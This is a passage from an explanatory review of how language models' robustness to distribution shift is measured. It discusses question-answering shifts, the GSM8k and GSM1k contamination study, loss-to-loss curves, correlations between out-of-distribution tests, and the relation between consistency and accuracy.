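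That would require recognising the group in new data. The paper tests its subsets on new models, but on the same images OODSelect chose. A stricter test would be to turn a subset into a rule, such as "infrared photographs", and check whether better models also do worse on new images that fit the rule. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to generate such descriptions automatically with language and vision models. They got phrases such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", but report that the results were inconsistent.

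## Language models: question answering, arithmetic and unknown training data

Researchers have also plotted in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy for language models, but they don't always mean the same thing by in-distribution. A classifier trained only on ImageNet has an obvious in-distribution test. The choice is less clear for a large language model, because it first learns to predict text from much of the web, often from data its developer keeps private, and may then answer questions without any training on the task.

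### Fifteen shifts in question answering

The clearest case is a model fine-tuned on a known dataset. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues) tests more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID dataset is SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 OOD datasets include questions about newspaper articles, Amazon reviews, film plots, medical papers and school textbooks.

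The F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct answers. If the right answer is "three" and the model answers "three newspapers", half of the model's words are correct (precision 0.5) and its answer includes the whole right answer (recall 1), so F1 is 2 · 0.5 · 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

Fully fine-tuned models set the baseline trend. They have an extra output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The other methods compare as follows:

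| Method | How the model learns the task | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on few examples, with the extra layer | Updates all weights on 16 to 1,024 examples | Close to the trend |
| RXF and FreeLB, designed for robustness | Fine-tunes with adversarial training | On the trend |
| Parameter-efficient tuning | Updates a small share of the weights | No clear change from full tuning |
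| Prompt fine-tuning | Learns to write out the answer as text | Above the trend, most clearly with few examples |
| In-context learning | Sees one or four solved examples in its input, with no change to the weights | Well above the trend |
| Zero-shot | Sees only the passage and the question | Well above the trend |

Awadalla and colleagues show most of these gains in plots and give few numbers, but they do compare the best fully fine-tuned model with the best model using in-context learning. The fine-tuned model scores more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, and the two do about equally well on the other datasets. The in-context model therefore has a much higher ρ but gives hardly any more correct answers under shift.

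Fine-tuning reduced ρ here, as it did for CLIP. When GPT models learned from 1,024 examples instead of 16, their SQuAD scores rose and their ρ fell. Part of the drop may come from plotting SQuAD scores on the horizontal axis, since SQuAD isn't in-distribution for a model that has never trained on it.

The model's design mattered little. Three families of architecture followed the same trend after full fine-tuning, and the size of BERT and GPT-2 models had no strong link with ρ. However, the families were trained on different text before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. The in-context tests cut each passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have removed the answer from some long passages and lowered those scores.

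Results differed among the 15 datasets that were averaged. On new Wikipedia questions, models lay close to the diagonal. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, all zero-shot and in-context models except two large ones lost their advantage. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, performance improved slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then quickly.

The plot shows only one training run for most fine-tuned models. Six runs of RoBERTa Large had almost the same average ρ, unlike the BERT runs, which differed widely on HANS. Averaging over 15 datasets probably explains part of this difference.

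### Arithmetic questions that models may have seen

A public test can end up in the training data of a model that learns from the web. The model can then answer some questions from memory, which raises its score without making it better at new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for this effect in GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Following the example of the second ImageNet test set, they had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

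The new problems were matched to those in GSM8k by the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones. GPT-2, which is older than GSM8k and so could not have been trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets, but it solved fewer than 1% of the problems, so its results are weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

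The new problems may be slightly easier than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues discarded about a third of the first drafts because a second person reached a different answer, which would tend to remove unclear questions. A harder test therefore doesn't explain why a model falls below the diagonal. An obvious explanation is that the model had already seen the old questions.

The table shows the average drop in accuracy from GSM8k to GSM1k for each model family, based on the results in the paper's latest version. The second prompt uses solved examples from outside GSM8k and a different answer format. A negative number means the models did better on the new GSM1k problems.

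| Family | Models | Average drop (points) | Range (points) | Average drop with the second prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 5.3 | 3.4 to 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 1.1 to 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | 2.3 | −0.1 to 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma | 4 | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.2 |
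| Gemini | 4 | −0.7 | −3.8 to 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that some model families are systematically overfitted to GSM8k and that the leading models show little sign of it. The pattern across families is more convincing than most of the individual drops. The drop exceeds 1.96 standard errors for 17 of the 63 models with the first prompt and 12 with the second, but for only five with both.

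The prompt can greatly change both a model's accuracy and its drop from the old problems to the new ones. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved 18.7% of the old problems with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, and its drop went from −3.1 points to 6.4. Automatic scoring also affects measured accuracy because it marks a correct answer wrong if the format is unexpected. When people scored Claude 3 Opus's answers instead, its GSM8k accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.5%. Its scores on the old and new problems were still nearly equal, and human scoring made no major difference to the drops of the other models checked.

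### Is memory the cause?

A model usually gives a higher probability to text from its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8k test questions, and compared it with the model's drop in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract reports 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the analysis section reports it as the correlation itself, which would make the square 0.13.

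The link between the probability a model assigns to the GSM8k test questions and its drop in accuracy is weak, and several models don't fit it. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the questions the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with further training on mathematics, had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a small number of GSM8k questions in their published training data and barely any drop. A high probability may also mean only that a model was trained on many similar problems.

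A model can score lower on new problems than on GSM8k without having seen the GSM8k test set in training, and having seen it doesn't always cause a drop. Developers may have trained on imitations of GSM8k problems, or over-tuned to the test set by choosing the version of a model that scored best on it.

A small drop isn't proof of clean training data either. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the problems unaided and remembers the answers to a random share c of the old test. Then

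old accuracy = a + c · (1 − a)

drop = c · (1 − a)

If c is 10%, the drop is 5 points for a model that solves half the problems unaided, but only 0.5 points for one that solves 95%. A strong model gains little from memory because it would have solved most of the remembered problems anyway.

This weakens one of the paper's arguments. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed test questions from the training data of its largest model alone, so they suspect that strong models learn to reason well enough to solve new problems even after seeing the test questions in training. By the formula, Mistral Medium's drop of 3.5 points corresponds to a c of about 14%, and the same share would give Mistral Large a drop of 2.1 points. The measured value was −0.1, with a standard error of about 1.4, so Mistral Large may not be an exception.

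Overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but it still solved half of GSM1k, not far behind Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

All of these models date from July 2024 or earlier, so their drops are not direct evidence about newer ones. Repeating the comparison would probably require new questions, because Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, and later models could have trained on it. The questions would also have to be harder, because when accuracy is near 100%, even heavy memorisation leaves almost no drop to measure.

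### How a leaked test changes ρ

GSM1k is meant to match GSM8k, so the natural reference there is the diagonal. On a plot with a real distribution shift, a leaked ID test moves a model to the right and makes it look less robust. Take the line from the first section's worked example and a model with a true ID accuracy of 70%:

| What the model remembers | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Predicted by the trend (%) | ρ (points) |
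|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 0 |
| 20% of the ID answers | 76.0 | 57.3 | 64.1 | −6.8 |
| 20% of the OOD answers | 70.0 | 65.8 | 57.3 | +8.5 |
| 20% of both | 76.0 | 65.8 | 64.1 | +1.7 |

The model's ability is the same in every row. For language models, the OOD tests are often as public as the ID test, so memorization can falsely raise or lower ρ. If every baseline model has memorized about as much as the model under test, the trend absorbs part of the error. This helps little when some developers filter their training data and others don't.

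### Plotting losses instead of accuracies

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training the models themselves. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plots more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Both axes show loss instead of accuracy. A model's loss on a question is higher when it assigns a lower probability to the correct answer, so better models are towards the bottom left.

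A model's loss can improve while its answer stays wrong. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 20% and that of a wrong option from 15% to 30%, its loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but it still picks the wrong option. Loss can therefore measure progress that doesn't change accuracy. For example, the model Mamba never did better than guessing on the ARC-Challenge science questions, but its loss there still followed a smooth curve.

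The curves have the form

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the losses on two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach on them with its training data, and K and κ are fitted numbers. After subtracting E_x and E_y, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope κ. The fit is less good early in training, when losses are high.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve:

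- Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. They compared FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and The Pile (a mixture of sources). Even removing duplicates from The Pile moved the curve slightly.
- Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into units, had a minor effect.
- Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, had a limited effect.
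- Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once, the learning rate, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay had almost none.

Some of the individual comparisons show how limited the effect of architecture was. All the models below have about 420 million parameters and had read about 8 billion tokens:

| Training text | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average loss on test questions | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
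|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 4.70 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 4.68 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.75 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.78 | 2.95 | 5.33 |

The average hides a trade-off between The Pile and C4. Training on C4 gives a lower loss on HellaSwag, where the model completes descriptions of everyday scenes, and training on The Pile does so on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On both tests, training data affects the loss more than architecture does.

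Architecture still matters somewhat. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba had a lower average test loss than Llama at the same FineWeb-Edu loss, and a pair of slightly smaller models differed in the same way. A group of downloaded Llama models also deviated from the curve, possibly because their first and last layers shared weights.

It is still unclear why the training text matters so much. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures may learn very similar representations from the same text, which would fit the earlier finding that ordinary ImageNet classifiers correctly classify mostly the same images. The researchers also say that a common training goal can't be the whole explanation, because even models trained on little text lie on the shared curve.

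A shift of the curve doesn't show that one training text makes models more robust, because the horizontal axis is the loss on FineWeb-Edu even for models trained on C4, which puts them at a disadvantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that they had no matched ID and OOD datasets, so they compared all combinations of validation text and test questions. Their conclusion that the training text matters most didn't depend on the choice of axis, but that choice can change which text appears better, as happened when Shi and colleagues used a second ID test set for CLIP.

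### Does a gain on one test carry over to another?

If ρ measured a general ability to cope with new data, a model with a high ρ on one shifted test should tend to have a high ρ on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues checked this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either the MNLI or the SNLI dataset. They tested checkpoints from each run on its training dataset and seven others.

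Simply correlating the scores on two OOD tests would mislead, because both usually improve as the model learns the task. They therefore fitted a curve that predicts each OOD score from the ID score, took the residuals, and correlated those. A residual is like ρ, except that the baseline consists of checkpoints of the same model. An invented run with four checkpoints shows why this step matters:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
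|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Accuracy on test A (%) | 51 | 57 | 65 | 75 |
| Accuracy on test B (%) | 44 | 51 | 56 | 59 |
| Residual on A (points) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Residual on B (points) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The accuracies on A and B have a correlation of 0.96, but the residuals have a correlation of −1. Whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B.

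The real models showed no general pattern. Some pairs of tests had strongly positive correlations and others negative ones, and the correlation for the same pair could be positive in one model and negative in another. The results didn't become more consistent with larger models or with either fine-tuning dataset. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers need several OOD tests before claiming that a model generalises well.

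The final accuracies point the same way. These are for the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs:

| Model | SNLI (ID, %) | MNLI (%) | SciTail (%) | ANLI (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

Guessing would give 50% on every test. OPT is 16 points better than OLMo2 on SciTail, which consists of science questions, but 20 points worse on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. Anyone who used only one of these tests would be confident about which model is more robust, but the other test would give the opposite answer. This agrees with *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which called the robustness of image classifiers "multivariate".

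The correlations are less reliable than these averages. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run resemble each other, so two scores that drift slowly can correlate strongly by chance, whether positively or negatively. With three runs per model, some of the disagreement between models could come from this drift. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the tests before fine-tuning. Their checks suggested that the models hadn't simply memorised the tests, but were otherwise mostly inconclusive.

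### Does robustness come with mastery of a task?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task, so researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. They call a model robust if it gives the same answer when the wording or settings change but the question doesn't.

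Nine open-weight models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each model answered every question 24 times, once for each combination of two phrasings, two or four solved examples, three noise conditions (including no noise) and two settings for randomness in the output. Output consistency is the share of questions for which all 24 of a model's outputs agree.

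Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.05. On IMDB, accuracy was 95% to 97% and consistency was 81% to 94%. High accuracy alone doesn't guarantee high consistency, because a model with 97% average accuracy over 24 versions could have consistency as low as 28% if its errors fell on different questions each time.

The paper's own baseline is a model whose errors are independent between versions. Such a model would answer all 24 correctly with probability 0.97²⁴, or 48%. This is a low baseline, because a question that is easy in one wording will usually be easy in another.

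The R² of 92.4% depends heavily on the wide range of difficulty across datasets, from an average accuracy of 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had accuracies within a point of each other, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. The line predicts a difference in consistency of about one point. With 100 questions per dataset, a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be chance.

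A model that is always wrong in the same way also gets a high consistency score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their claim with results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR scores robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies. On FinQA, its set of financial questions, the least accurate of 14 models solved 4% of the problems and had the highest robustness score, 0.63.

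Their result resembles the baseline trend in image classification, but it concerns rewordings of the same questions, and they say it may not hold for stronger changes or adversarial attacks. Measuring consistency separately is still useful, because someone choosing between the two gpt-oss models for BoolQ would learn almost nothing about their consistency from their accuracy.

### What in-distribution can mean when the training data are secret

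For a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, in-distribution can mean from the same source as the fine-tuning data. For a model that has only read general text, it could mean held-out text from the same collection, as in the experiments with FineWeb-Edu. Both definitions require knowing what the model trained on. OLMo2's training text is open, but Boglioni and colleagues found it too large to search easily for their test sets.

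If the developer discloses nothing about the training data, the horizontal axis is only accuracy on a reference test. A plot can still show which models do unusually well on a second test, but not whether they do so because they are robust, were trained on questions similar to those in the second test, or were trained on little data resembling the reference test. Using several in-distribution test sets, as Shi and colleagues did, doesn't solve this because it requires a test set for each training source, and the sources are unknown.

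Newly written questions help with one part of the problem. They can't have been in the training data of a model that is older than they are, but they aren't necessarily out-of-distribution. GSM1k imitates GSM8k as closely as possible, so a drop between them measures overfitting to the old test and not a loss under distribution shift. Three tests would separate the two. If S is the old public test, S′ a new test of the same kind and T a new test of a different kind, a model's total drop in accuracy A splits into

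A(S) − A(T) = [A(S) − A(S′)] + [A(S′) − A(T)]

If S and S′ are equally difficult, the first bracket is the effect of overfitting. The second is the effect of the shift. To calculate ρ, one would plot accuracy on S′ on the horizontal axis for every model, including those used to fit the trend.

The choice of in-distribution test can change ρ by more than most of the robustness gains in this field. Math-Shepherd solved 82.6% of GSM8k and 75.4% of GSM1k. The line from the first section predicts 72.3% OOD accuracy from the GSM8k score and 63.4% from the GSM1k score, so the model's ρ would differ by about 9 points depending on which test measured in-distribution accuracy.
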